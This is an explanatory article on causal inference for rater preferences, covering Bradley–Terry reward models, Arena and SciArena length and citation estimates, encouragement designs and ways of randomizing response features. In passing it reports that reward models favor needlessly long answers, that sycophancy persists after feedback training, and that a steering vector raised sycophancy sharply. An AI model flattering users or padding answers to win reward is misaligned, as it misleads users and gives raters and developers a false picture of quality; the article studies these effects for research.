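# Randomized changes to model outputs as instruments for estimating what raters value

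## Why ratings alone do not show what raters value

Developers of AI language models learn what people want from a response mostly by collecting judgments. Raters score a response or choose between two, and developers use large numbers of these judgments to rank and train models. Highly rated responses tend to share certain features, such as length, a confident tone, citations and flattery. These features may not cause the high ratings, because a long response usually differs from a short one in other ways too. One way to test whether they do is to use instrumental variables, a family of statistical methods that economists have developed since the 1920s. A researcher changes responses at random, for example by adding an instruction to write more to half of the requests. The researcher then measures how much the change affected the feature, and uses the difference in ratings to estimate the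 feature's effect on human judgment.

### From ratings to a reward model

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most preference datasets contain a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected, though some contain rankings of several responses, scores on a scale or written critiques. To collect a pair, a developer samples two responses to the same prompt from one model and asks a rater which one they prefer, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). For one dataset in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), three to five skilled annotators instead rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers later converted the helpfulness scores into pairs. Pairs may be more dependable than direct scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social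 Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores inferred from pairwise comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings, at least for the social-science concepts studied.

The usual model of a pairwise choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score $r$. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

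$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A's chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.4 logits gives it about 60%.

A reward model is a model that developers train on such choices to predict how highly a response will rate. Typically it is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $\hat r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. For each pair in the data, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

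$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big),$$

which pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and the result is a proxy for human judgment and no direct measurement of it. The number stands for whatever the raters were reacting to in the responses they happened to see. Developers then train the language model itself to produce responses with high predicted reward.

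A mere correlation starts to do damage at that last step. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) collects earlier findings that reward models often favor longer answers even when these are no more helpful, and that sycophancy persists in models after training on human feedback. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly features like these correlate with human labels and with a reward model's choices, and warns that a modest correlation in the training labels can become a much stronger one in the model.

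Suppose raters choose longer responses more often. They may like length itself, in which case padding a response would raise its rating. Or they may like complete answers, which tend to be longer, in which case padding would raise the reward model's score but not raters' ratings. Both explanations predict the same correlation, but they have opposite implications for whether a developer should reward length. Much of the work on fixing reward models assumes which explanation is right. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts length and formatting among the "spurious attributes" that correlate with preferences without determining quality, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) places length and stylistic bias among the factors that do not influence the true reward. This may be a sensible view of quality, but whether it describes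 what influences actual raters is an empirical question.

### Two recent estimates

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the best current estimate for length. It uses votes from Arena, an online platform where users type a prompt, see anonymous responses from two randomly chosen models side by side, and may vote for either one, declare a tie or call both bad. The sample has 128,317 English-language comparisons of 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The researchers recorded thirteen features of each response, including length, lists, headers, tables, emoji, links, tone and hedging, and used a language model to score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

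They then fitted an elaborate relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out the subscripts for users and prompts, the value of a response from model $m$ is

$$V = \beta' x + \delta_m - \beta^A L(s) + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{shown on the right}\}.$$

Here $x$ contains the thirteen features, and $\delta_m$ is a constant for each model that captures whatever makes its responses more or less popular overall. $L(s)$ is the loss from an accuracy score $s$ below 10. The weights in $\beta$ and $\beta^A$ vary with the user and the content of the prompt. "Both bad" is a third option.

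The average coefficient on length is 0.39 logits, with a standard error of 0.01, so a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical rival should win about 60% of the time. The researchers took the logarithm of length, so a standard deviation corresponds to a ratio of lengths. The 10th and 90th percentiles in their sample are 81 and 1,700 tokens (word fragments), which implies a ratio of roughly three if log length is close to bell-shaped. Preferences vary across users, and the model implies that 9% prefer the shorter response.

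This is careful work, and the tiny standard error might tempt a reader to take 60% as what would happen if someone made a response longer. The standard error measures only sampling noise, however. Arena picks the models at random, but nobody picks the lengths at random, and the coefficient is the effect of length only if nothing else that raters care about varies with length once the listed controls are in. Suppose, in a simple linear version, that a rating depends on length $D$ and completeness $C$:

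$$Y = \beta D + \gamma C + \text{noise}.$$

A regression of $Y$ on $D$ alone then gives $\beta + \gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is the increase in completeness per unit of length. Even if raters are indifferent to length, so that $\beta = 0$, the estimate is $\gamma\delta$, which looks like a preference for length. Completeness could bias the estimates here because the accuracy rubric instructed the scoring model to disregard helpfulness, so a response with one more useful step can be longer and better without scoring higher on accuracy. The paper's benchmark coefficient is an example of how much an estimate can change when related variables are added. Ten extra points on a benchmark of model intelligence are associated with 0.25 logits of extra popularity when the statistical model includes no response features, but with only 0.11 once it includes style and accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues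 interpret the benchmark coefficient in their main model as descriptive, not causal, and they acknowledge that some of what they treat as random noise may reflect response features they did not model. The same caution applies to length. It matters most for their simulations of steering, in which a model is instructed to suit a user's tastes, because they scored the new responses with the estimated coefficients and collected no new human votes.

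Citations raise the same difficulty, as Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They analyzed pairwise judgments of answers to scientific questions from two datasets. In SciArena, 102 researchers voted on responses by 23 models, giving 12,249 comparisons. ResearchQA added 169 comparisons, with 31 PhD-level annotators. They used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates average associations while letting them vary by group (such as question type), and controlled for length, the amount of unique content in each response and, where the data allowed, which models wrote the pair.

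In SciArena, a response whose citations were more diverse by one standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, and one with more citations in total was 3.5 points less likely. The differences in ResearchQA were in the same directions but larger, at 11.7 points up and 6.5 down. Experts may dislike many references to the same few papers, but it could also be that weaker answers contain more references and the experts were marking down the answers for their weakness. Hou and colleagues state that their results "reflect correlations, not causal relationships", and observe that the reason for a preference is often unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it.

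The length estimates from SciArena and ResearchQA give reason to doubt that the Arena figure applies elsewhere. In SciArena, the association between length and winning was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In ResearchQA, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. The three groups of raters may have different tastes, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of the estimates is confounded. But every ResearchQA comparison is between the same two models, and the regression has no separate term for the model. If one model tends to write longer and better answers, the length estimate will also reflect their quality.

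In one part of the paper, Hou and colleagues randomly picked one of the two responses to each ResearchQA item and corrupted its reference list, leaving the text unchanged. Inserting wrong years or scrambling the words of the titles lowered the preference for the corrupted response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. This result is causal because they chose which response to corrupt at random. However, the judges were four language models, so it is not evidence about people.

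### Where the confounding comes from

A confounder is something that affects both the feature being studied and the rating. The obvious confounders are the other qualities of the text, such as completeness. They are also the hardest to control for, because nobody can list everything a reader might like in a page of prose. The measurements researchers do have are rough. When a second language model re-scored the accuracy of Arena responses, it put only 46% of those first scored in the middle band back in that band. Controlling for such a noisy score removes only part of the confounding from the quality it is meant to measure.

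The model that wrote the response is another source of confounding, because some models both write longer answers and answer better. Including a constant for each model adjusts only for average differences between models. In the Arena data, those differences account for 9% of the variance in judged accuracy, and the rest is among responses from the same model. If a model's better answers are also its longer ones, the constant does not correct for that.

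Differences in prompt difficulty matter most when raters score responses on a scale. If hard questions draw long answers and low scores, length will appear to lower scores even if raters like it. Pairwise comparisons remove most of this problem because both responses answer the same prompt, but some of it remains. On a hard mathematics problem, the longer response may be the one that completes the argument, while on an easy one it may just be wordy. In the Arena estimates, a one-standard-deviation shift in one of the researchers' summaries of prompt content raises the longer response's win rate from 60% to 66%.

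Ratings also depend on who gives them. Some people score everything generously, and if they also see longer responses than others do, their generosity can look like a preference for length. On platforms like Arena, raters write their own prompts, so someone who enjoys detail will tend to ask for it and get it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this case with a parameter $\rho$, the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's own objective. With two types, $\rho = 0.5$ means that the match is random and the confounding disappears. Voting on Arena is also voluntary, and users may be more likely to vote when they like a response.

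### Randomization and the instrument

Statisticians define the effect of a feature using potential outcomes. For each response $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the rating it would get with the feature and $Y_i(0)$ the rating it would get without it. The effect of the feature on that rating is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody observes both ratings, so researchers compare the average ratings of responses with and without the feature. This comparison is fair only if the two groups would have the same average rating if neither had the feature. Assigning the feature by coin flip makes the groups comparable on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The idea goes back to agricultural field trials, where experimenters could assign fertilizer to plots by lot. Economists began instead with people who choose their own treatments. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes this as a contrast between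 chance and choice, because people who choose a treatment were different to begin with. Responses are closer to the economists' case, since whatever made a response long may also affect its rating.

A researcher can't set the length or warmth of a text without changing other things about it, which rules out the natural remedy of randomizing the feature itself. The researcher can instead randomize an encouragement, such as an instruction to be brief, which works on some requests and fails on others. This is called an encouragement design. Powers and Swinton (1984), in *Effects of self-study for coachable test item types*, ran an early one on preparation for the Graduate Record Examinations, the American admissions test for graduate study. They mailed preparation materials to random samples from a pool of 6,600 candidates about five weeks before the test and encouraged about half of the candidates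 to study them, but each candidate decided whether to do so. Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, used the design to work out, in terms of potential outcomes, what it means for one cause to act through another. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a working paper published in a journal in 1996, connected this work to the instrumental variables used in economics.

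The standard teaching example is a study of flu shots in a primary-care practice, where McDonald and colleagues randomly chose some physicians to receive reminders when a patient was due for a vaccination. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalyzed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980, a bad flu year. Vaccinated and unvaccinated patients went to hospital with respiratory trouble that winter at almost the same rate, 8.4% and 8.5%. But the vaccinated patients were older and had more chronic lung disease, so this comparison is confounded, just as a comparison of ratings by response length is. Comparing patients by whether their physician received reminders avoids this problem because the reminders were assigned at random.

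| | No reminder | Reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a flu shot | 19.0% | 30.7% | +11.7 points |
| Went to hospital | 9.2% | 7.8% | −1.4 points |

The difference in flu shots is the first stage, the effect of the push on the treatment. The difference in hospital stays is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of the push on the outcome whether or not the treatment changed. An instrumental-variable estimate scales up the intention-to-treat effect to account for the small share of patients whose vaccination depended on the reminder, called compliers. The average effect among compliers is the local average treatment effect. Hirano and colleagues, who also use age and lung disease, estimate this effect as a fall of 8.2 percentage points in hospital stays, with a wide margin of error (a standard deviation of 6.8 points).

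In the ratings setting, the reminder corresponds to a random change to the response (the push), the flu shot to the feature, and the hospital stay to the rating. $Z$ is 1 if the push is given and 0 if not, $D_i(z)$ is whether the feature appears when $Z=z$, and $Y_i(z,d)$ is the rating under push $z$ and feature $d$. The push is an instrument if four assumptions hold.

1. Relevance: the push moves the feature, so the average of $D_i(1) - D_i(0)$ is not zero. An instruction to add citations is useless as an instrument if the responses come back with the usual number.
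2. Random assignment: $Z$ is independent of all the potential outcomes $D_i(z)$ and $Y_i(z,d)$. A random number decides which responses get the push, and neither the prompt nor the rater has any say.
3. Exclusion: $Y_i(1,d) = Y_i(0,d)$. The push affects the rating only by way of the feature. An instruction to write more that also brings in headings and worked examples breaks this assumption if raters care about headings and worked examples.
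4. Monotonicity: $D_i(1) \ge D_i(0)$ for every $i$. The push never removes the feature from a response that would otherwise have had it, as might happen if an instruction to sound confident led a model to add a disclaimer.

The experimenter can ensure random assignment by design and check relevance in the data. Exclusion and monotonicity are harder to establish because they concern pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. Data can sometimes refute these two assumptions but never confirm them.

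Exclusion is the assumption most likely to fail, and it is in doubt even for the flu reminders. A physician who gets a reminder might vaccinate earlier in the season or advise a frail patient to avoid crowds. Hirano and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption for patients who would have had the shot anyway, for whom the reminder could not have worked through vaccination. They estimated that hospital stays fell by 5.3 points among those patients and by 3.7 points among the compliers. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a good part of the benefit came from other things the reminder prompted physicians to do.

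## Choosing the effect to estimate and deciding whether an instrument is needed

A clinic deciding whether to send flu reminders does not need an instrument. The difference in hospital stays between patients randomly assigned to get reminders and those who were not estimates the effect of sending them, however they worked. A patient deciding whether to get the shot needs to know the effect of the vaccine itself, and using the reminders as an instrument to estimate it requires extra assumptions. The same distinction applies to research on raters. The question "do raters like warm responses?" can refer to at least five effects. A difference between two averages is enough to estimate some of them, but even an instrument is not enough to estimate one of the others.

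### Five effects

Let $Y_i(x)$ be the rating that rater $i$ would give to text $x$. The content of the text consists of the feature under study, $D$, which is 1 if present and 0 if not, and everything else, $B$, so $Y_i(x) = Y_i(d,b)$. As before, $Z$ is 1 if the model gets the random push, and $Y_i(Z{=}1)$ is the rating of whatever the model then writes. Let $\tilde D_i$ be the feature as rater $i$ perceives it.

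| Effect | Notation | A decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| One whole response against another | $E[Y_i(x) - Y_i(x')]$ | Which of two prewritten refusals to use |
| An instruction to the model | $E[Y_i(Z{=}1) - Y_i(Z{=}0)]$ | Whether to add "be warm" to the model's standing instructions |
| A feature with all else fixed (isolated effect) | $E[Y_i(1,B) - Y_i(0,B)]$ | Whether a reward model should give credit for warmth itself |
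| A feature with what accompanies it (bundled effect) | $E[Y_i(1,B) \mid D=1] - E[Y_i(0,B) \mid D=0]$ | Whether to show users the warmer of two drafts |
| A feature as perceived | $E[Y_i(\tilde D_i{=}1) - Y_i(\tilde D_i{=}0)]$ | Whether to make existing warmth easier to notice |

Comparing whole responses is like running A/B tests on web pages. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) contrasts such tests, which compare blocks of text without trying to understand why one does better, with research on the features inside a text. Studying features is harder because researchers can usually randomize only whole texts. The effect of an instruction is the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over everything the model might write with and without the instruction, including responses in which the model did not follow it.

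The difference between the isolated and the bundled effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that warmth alone raises a rating by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and that flattery lowers it by 0.5. Suppose also that 60% of the model's warm responses flatter the user, against 10% of its other responses to the same prompts. The isolated effect of warmth is 0.3, but the bundled effect is only

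$$0.3 - 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.05.$$

If an instruction raises the share of warm responses from 30% to 70% without otherwise changing the responses, its effect is $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. Each of these numbers is a correct answer to some version of the question about warmth.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, formally define the isolated effect as the effect of a feature when the rest of the text follows the same distribution whether or not the feature is there. The analyst has to choose that distribution. They contrast this with the "natural" effect, in which the rest of the text varies with the feature as it usually does. *Text-Transport* (2023) had favored the natural effect, arguing that some isolated effects are hard to interpret. For example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and it isn't obvious what optimism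 without any would be. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, also consider the bundled effect the relevant one for a platform deciding whether to steer its system toward a feature.

For training on a reward model, however, the isolated effect matters more. A developer who picks the warmer of two drafts also gets the flattery that usually comes with warmth. Training can separate the two, because a model rewarded for warmth may learn to produce it in forms that were rare in the rated data. An estimate that combines the effects of warmth and flattery then poorly predicts how raters will respond.

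*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the effect of telling a writer to use a property, such as politeness, from the effect of a reader perceiving it. The paper's proof that the two are equal assumes that readers perceive exactly what writers intend. If the writer is a language model, this assumption can fail because the model doesn't follow the instruction or because the rater doesn't notice the property.

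### Randomly assigned texts as experiments

Many rating datasets already contain a randomized experiment. Crowdsourcing platforms often hand out texts to annotators at random, so annotators' tastes have no influence on what they read. (Arena is different, because its users write their own prompts.) Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, use such data to tune language models. They write $g(x)$ for the average rating that text $x$ would get if everyone in the population read it. Under random assignment, the people who happened to read $x$ are a fair sample, and their average rating estimates $g(x)$. The value of a language model $f$ is the average of $g$ over the texts it writes:

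$$V(f) = \sum_x p(x)\, g(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$. To estimate this value, they multiply each observed rating by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned the text, and average the results. A text that the model writes twice as often as the experiment showed it therefore counts double. The estimate is unbiased if the assignment probabilities are known and the experiment could have shown any text that the model might write. A second version adds predicted ratings to reduce the noise, and it stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

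Lin and colleagues ran one of their tests on data from an experiment about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020. Each text combined two or three of seven themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, with a randomly chosen passage for each theme. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. To simulate severe confounding, Lin and colleagues flipped the sign of every rating in the data used to train the predictions. A language model tuned only on the predicted ratings became significantly worse, while one tuned with the combined method did not.

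This supports the case for keeping some randomized data, though the test has weaknesses. Flipped signs are a cruder problem than a real confounder. The researchers found that estimating the assignment probabilities helped in practice, but doing so weakens the guarantee. GPT-4 judged which texts were better, and its agreement with human annotators was low (0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the humans agreed with each other even less (0.17).

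No feature appears in $V(f)$. Randomly assigning texts to raters removes confounders on the rater's side, such as generosity or an interest in certain topics, but not confounders within the text, such as the completeness of longer answers.

### When a difference in averages is enough

Whether a study needs an instrument depends on whether the researcher randomized the cause whose effect they want to estimate. If they did, the difference in average ratings is the estimate. For example, a developer who randomizes an instruction to decide whether to deploy it doesn't need an instrument, even if the model follows the instruction only half the time, because the model would presumably follow it about as often after deployment.

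A plain comparison also gives the effect of a feature if the texts are fixed in advance, the researcher can edit the feature exactly, and each rater is randomly assigned a version. For example, a researcher could take responses that open with a compliment, delete the compliment and nothing else, and randomly show each rater either the original or the edited version. If $Z = 1$ for the original, then $D_i(z) = z in every case, so the first stage is exactly 1 and an instrumental-variable estimate would equal the difference in averages. Hou and colleagues used this kind of design when they corrupted the reference lists of randomly chosen responses and left the text unchanged.

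An exact edit also holds $B$ fixed, so it gives an isolated effect for the kind of text that the researcher edited. Deleting compliments gives their effect in responses that originally had them. This could be quite different from their effect in responses that had none, which the researcher can estimate by inserting compliments. For example, raters may like a compliment in an answer to a beginner's question but find it annoying in a terse answer about tax law.

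Few features allow an edit this clean, and length and warmth are not among them.

### When an instrument adds something

An instrument is useful when the researcher wants to estimate the effect of a feature but could only randomize something that influences it. In the warmth example, assuming the instruction never made a response colder, it changed 40% of the responses, and the other 60% would have been equally warm without it. The difference in average ratings is therefore much smaller than the effect of a warm response. Sorting the responses by how warm they turned out and comparing those groups would be a mistake, because the model may respond more warmly to easy questions. An instrumental-variable estimate avoids this problem by using the randomized comparison.

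Perception can create the same problem even when the researcher fully controls the text. Two raters can disagree about whether the same sentence is warm, so randomizing the text influences the perceived feature but does not fully determine it. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using the feature in the text as an instrument for the perceived one.

In deployed systems, users' requests shape the responses they get, and nobody assigns the features of those responses at random. But the company may have randomly given some users a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). As Athey and colleagues note, a prompt that promotes friendliness raises it on average, though not in every reply. The prompt version is therefore a candidate instrument for friendliness.

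### Conversations that users help to shape

In a conversation, the rater helps to produce what is rated. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, work out the consequences for experiments in political science. They imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then surveys their attitudes to democratic institutions. Two participants, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, get the uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon steers the conversation toward civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates.

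The two had the same assignment but very different conversations, and the difference came from traits that probably also affect their views of democracy. Comparing people who had civil conversations with people who had uncivil ones is therefore confounded, even though the assignment was random. Fresh and Shin respond by separating several possible causes, including these five:

- The assignment $z$ is the condition in which the researcher places a person. Its effect is $E[Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')]$, and the therapist counts in full even though her conversation became civil.
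- The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the chatbot turns the conversation so far into its next message. Its effect, $E[Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(\pi')]$, is relevant to choosing which system to deploy.
- A message $a$ has an effect relative to another message $a'$ after the same history $h$, namely $E[Y_i(h,a) - Y_i(h,a')]$.
- A realized feature $D$ is a property of the conversation that took place, such as how uncivil it was. Its effect is $E[Y_i(d) - Y_i(d')]$.
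- Dosage $E_i$ is cumulative exposure to the feature, such as the number of uncivil turns. Its effect is $E[Y_i(e) - Y_i(e')]$, and it matters if one rude remark does little harm but ten do a lot.

Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of the assignment. It is also enough to estimate the effect of the chatbot's policy if that policy stays the same for everyone, which it would not if the chatbot learned from earlier participants or the company updated it halfway through. It is not enough to estimate the effect of a later message, because the participant helped shape the conversation that led to it. For that case, Fresh and Shin suggest letting the conversation run to a certain turn and then choosing the next message at random. This gives the effect of the message at the points where the researcher intervened. The effect may differ elsewhere, since the same expression of concern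 can seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one.

For a realized feature, they propose using the assignment as an instrument. The target is then a local average treatment effect: the average of $Y_i(d) - Y_i(d')$ among people whose conversations would show the feature at level $d$ under one assignment and $d'$ under the other. In the example, this is the effect of incivility on people like the troll. The study gives no estimate for people like the therapist, who would have had a civil conversation either way. The assumptions are also strong. An adversarial chatbot may make some users hostile and others conciliatory, which would violate monotonicity. A chatbot told to show empathy may also have longer conversations and win more trust, which would violate exclusion if length or trust affects the outcome directly.

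The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often conversations diverge like this. The same reasoning applies to any study where people rate a whole conversation, since a user who enjoys detail can make the conversation longer by asking follow-up questions. Studies where people rate one reply to a fixed prompt avoid this problem because the rater cannot influence the text.

### What an instrument cannot separate

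An instrument corrects for the push changing the feature only some of the time, but not for other features changing along with it. In the warmth example, the instruction raised ratings by 0.02 and the share of warm responses by 0.4. The instrumental-variable estimate is $0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05$, which is the bundled effect. The isolated effect is six times as large, and a bigger sample would only make the estimate of 0.05 more precise.

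Whether this is an error depends on what $D$ stands for. If $D$ means warm responses as this model writes them, including their flattery, the instruction affects ratings only through $D$ and the exclusion restriction holds. If $D$ means warmth alone, the instruction also affects ratings through flattery and the restriction fails, even though the data are the same. An instruction that also changed how much the warm responses flatter would not give an estimate of either effect.

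Fresh and Shin give a formula for the discrepancy when an analyst compares texts with and without a feature. The observed difference minus the isolated effect is

$$\big(E[Y_i(1,B) \mid D{=}1] - E[Y_i(1,B)]\big) - \big(E[Y_i(0,B) \mid D{=}0] - E[Y_i(0,B)]\big).$$

In the example, this is $-0.25$ (0.05 minus 0.3). It is zero if the other properties of a text are independent of the feature, but they rarely are, because both come from the same words.

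The alternative to an exact edit is to adjust for $B$ statistically, which requires a numerical summary of everything in the text apart from the feature. Lin and colleagues, in their work on isolated effects, find that a crude summary leaves out properties raters care about, while a detailed one makes it hard to find texts that match on everything except the feature. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) quantify the second problem in *The Confounder Trap*. If a classifier can tell from the summary whether the feature is present with only a 1% error rate, their bound implies that at most 10% of texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of containing the feature, given the summary. The rest have almost no counterparts to compare them with. They propose masking the words that define the feature before computing the summary. This works best for features that consist of particular words, such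 as hedges, and is harder to apply to something like warmth.

Reward models face the same difficulty, since they have to predict how raters would respond to texts that nobody has rated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* sets out what this requires. Under three standard assumptions, associations in preference data have a causal interpretation:

1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if shown that prompt and those two responses.
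2. Unconfoundedness: nothing unobserved affects both which texts a rater sees and which response the rater prefers.
3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing.

Positivity has little practical use for whole texts because nearly every response is unique. The researchers replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features captures everything in the text that influences the rating. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features can occur. Even this weaker version of positivity can nearly fail, since complete answers, for example, are rarely succinct.

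They tested the consequences on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for how truthful a response is and how well it follows instructions. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on samples in which the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9 (it is 0.63 in the full dataset). As the correlation rose, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. Accuracy fell more, from 64.5% to 57.8%, on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better (guessing would give 50%).

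A second experiment varied how closely users' goals matched the prompts they wrote. When the match was random in training, the best of three reward models was 63.7% accurate for users whose prompts did not fit their goal. When the match was perfect in training, the same model's accuracy for these users was 53.5%. Its accuracy on matched prompts rose slightly, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement. Both experiments measure how well reward models handle correlated features. Because they used synthetic preferences, they are not evidence of what people value.

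Better model architectures helped when the correlations were moderate, but none was enough in the extreme case. The researchers therefore recommend that developers collect data by generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one feature and asking people to choose between them. They acknowledge that this is feasible only if developers can make a language model vary one feature at a time.

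## Designing the random change to responses

No current method can change one feature of a response on demand without changing others. A researcher can add an instruction to the system prompt, insert fixed text, change how the response appears on screen, alter the model's internal activations, or have a second model rewrite the response. These methods differ in how reliably they change the intended feature and in what else they change.

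### Instructions in the system prompt

An instruction takes the least effort to set up, and it can target almost anything a person can describe. How well it works depends on the feature. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven models on single instructions. All seven avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time when asked to, but they avoided unsupported superlatives only 66% to 79% of the time.

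However, a high compliance rate does not guarantee a strong first stage. Models probably seldom contradict themselves anyway, so telling them to avoid contradictions may change almost nothing despite near-perfect compliance. The instruction about superlatives could easily be the better instrument.

The first-stage effect of a length instruction can be far from what its wording suggests. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports how long responses on 28 topics were under caps of 50 to 1,000 words. Under the 1,000-word cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 880 words and Grok 4 about 280. Every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under this cap as with no cap, so a researcher who used it as the "be brief" condition would have made responses longer. Shorter targets are easier to hit. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that the gap between requested and actual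 length grew with the length of the text in all three models it tested.

An instruction can change anything in a response, because the model writes a new one from scratch. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that responses in a friendly style also came across as less professional. The model, Gemma-4-E4B, expressed friendliness through enthusiasm, contractions and follow-up questions, and a rater may have views on each.

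Users can also undo the instruction during a conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, simulated users who asked the model partway through to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models following a prompted persona moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behavior.

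### Fixed text and display changes

With a fixed template, the researcher writes a sentence, such as a compliment or an expression of doubt, and a random number, rather than the model, determines which responses get it. As with an exact edit, the first stage is 1 and the rest of the text stays the same.

The drawback is that the study then estimates the effect of that particular sentence, which will not suit every response. Raters who see the same sentence in ten responses will also notice it. Drawing at random from a few dozen sentences helps with both problems, although none of them will fit a response as well as a sentence the model wrote for it.

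Display changes don't alter the wording of a response. To study citations, for example, a researcher could find sources for every response in advance and then randomly show or hide them. This is certain to change the number of visible citations, and it keeps the claims identical. It can still affect ratings in ways that have little to do with the number of citations, because a list of sources makes the response look longer and gives the rater something to check. If a rater follows a link and finds that the source doesn't support the claim, the rating may drop.

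### Changes to the model's internal activations

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait and add a multiple of it while the model writes. Adjusting the multiplier controls the trait's strength more finely than changing adjectives in a prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is mostly limited to open-weight models.

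Kirk and colleagues used steering to vary how strongly Llama 3.1 70B sought a relationship with the user. They trained 32 candidate vectors and picked one that had a large effect without making the text less coherent. Each unit of steering raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for equivalent steps in prompts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. These are different models, so the method may not explain the whole difference. When simulated users asked for another style, the strongly steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points.

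Within the range the researchers used in their trials, scores on most of twelve benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's, but sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the lowest setting they tested to 88.6% at the highest. Anyone who uses this vector as an instrument will estimate the combined effect of relationship-seeking and flattery.

Other evaluations of steering are less favorable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small models. Every activation-steering method that had a larger effect than the better of the two prompting methods also had larger side effects. In English on the smaller model, that prompting method raised expression of the target concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.11. The strongest steering method raised expression by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48.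 *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average relevance score of 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines.

It is also hard to predict which vectors will have side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these side effects, so a vector that points away from flattery may still increase it. Kirk and colleagues did better than most by putting a lot of work into a single vector. A prompt is usually a better choice for a study that needs only two or three levels of a feature in single responses.

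### Rewrites by a second model

A rewrite starts from an existing response, so the two versions share a topic and most of their claims. Researchers typically ask the rewriter to make the response longer or more positive and change nothing else.

Models are not good at changing one attribute of a response without changing others. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and it says that people "may experience" the benefits. If raters prefer this version, they could be responding to its length, its detail or its caution. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) addresses this by constructing pairs with the same meaning but different lengths.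 But the only way to lengthen a text without changing its meaning is to make it wordier, so these pairs are informative about padding, which is only one of the ways a response can be long.

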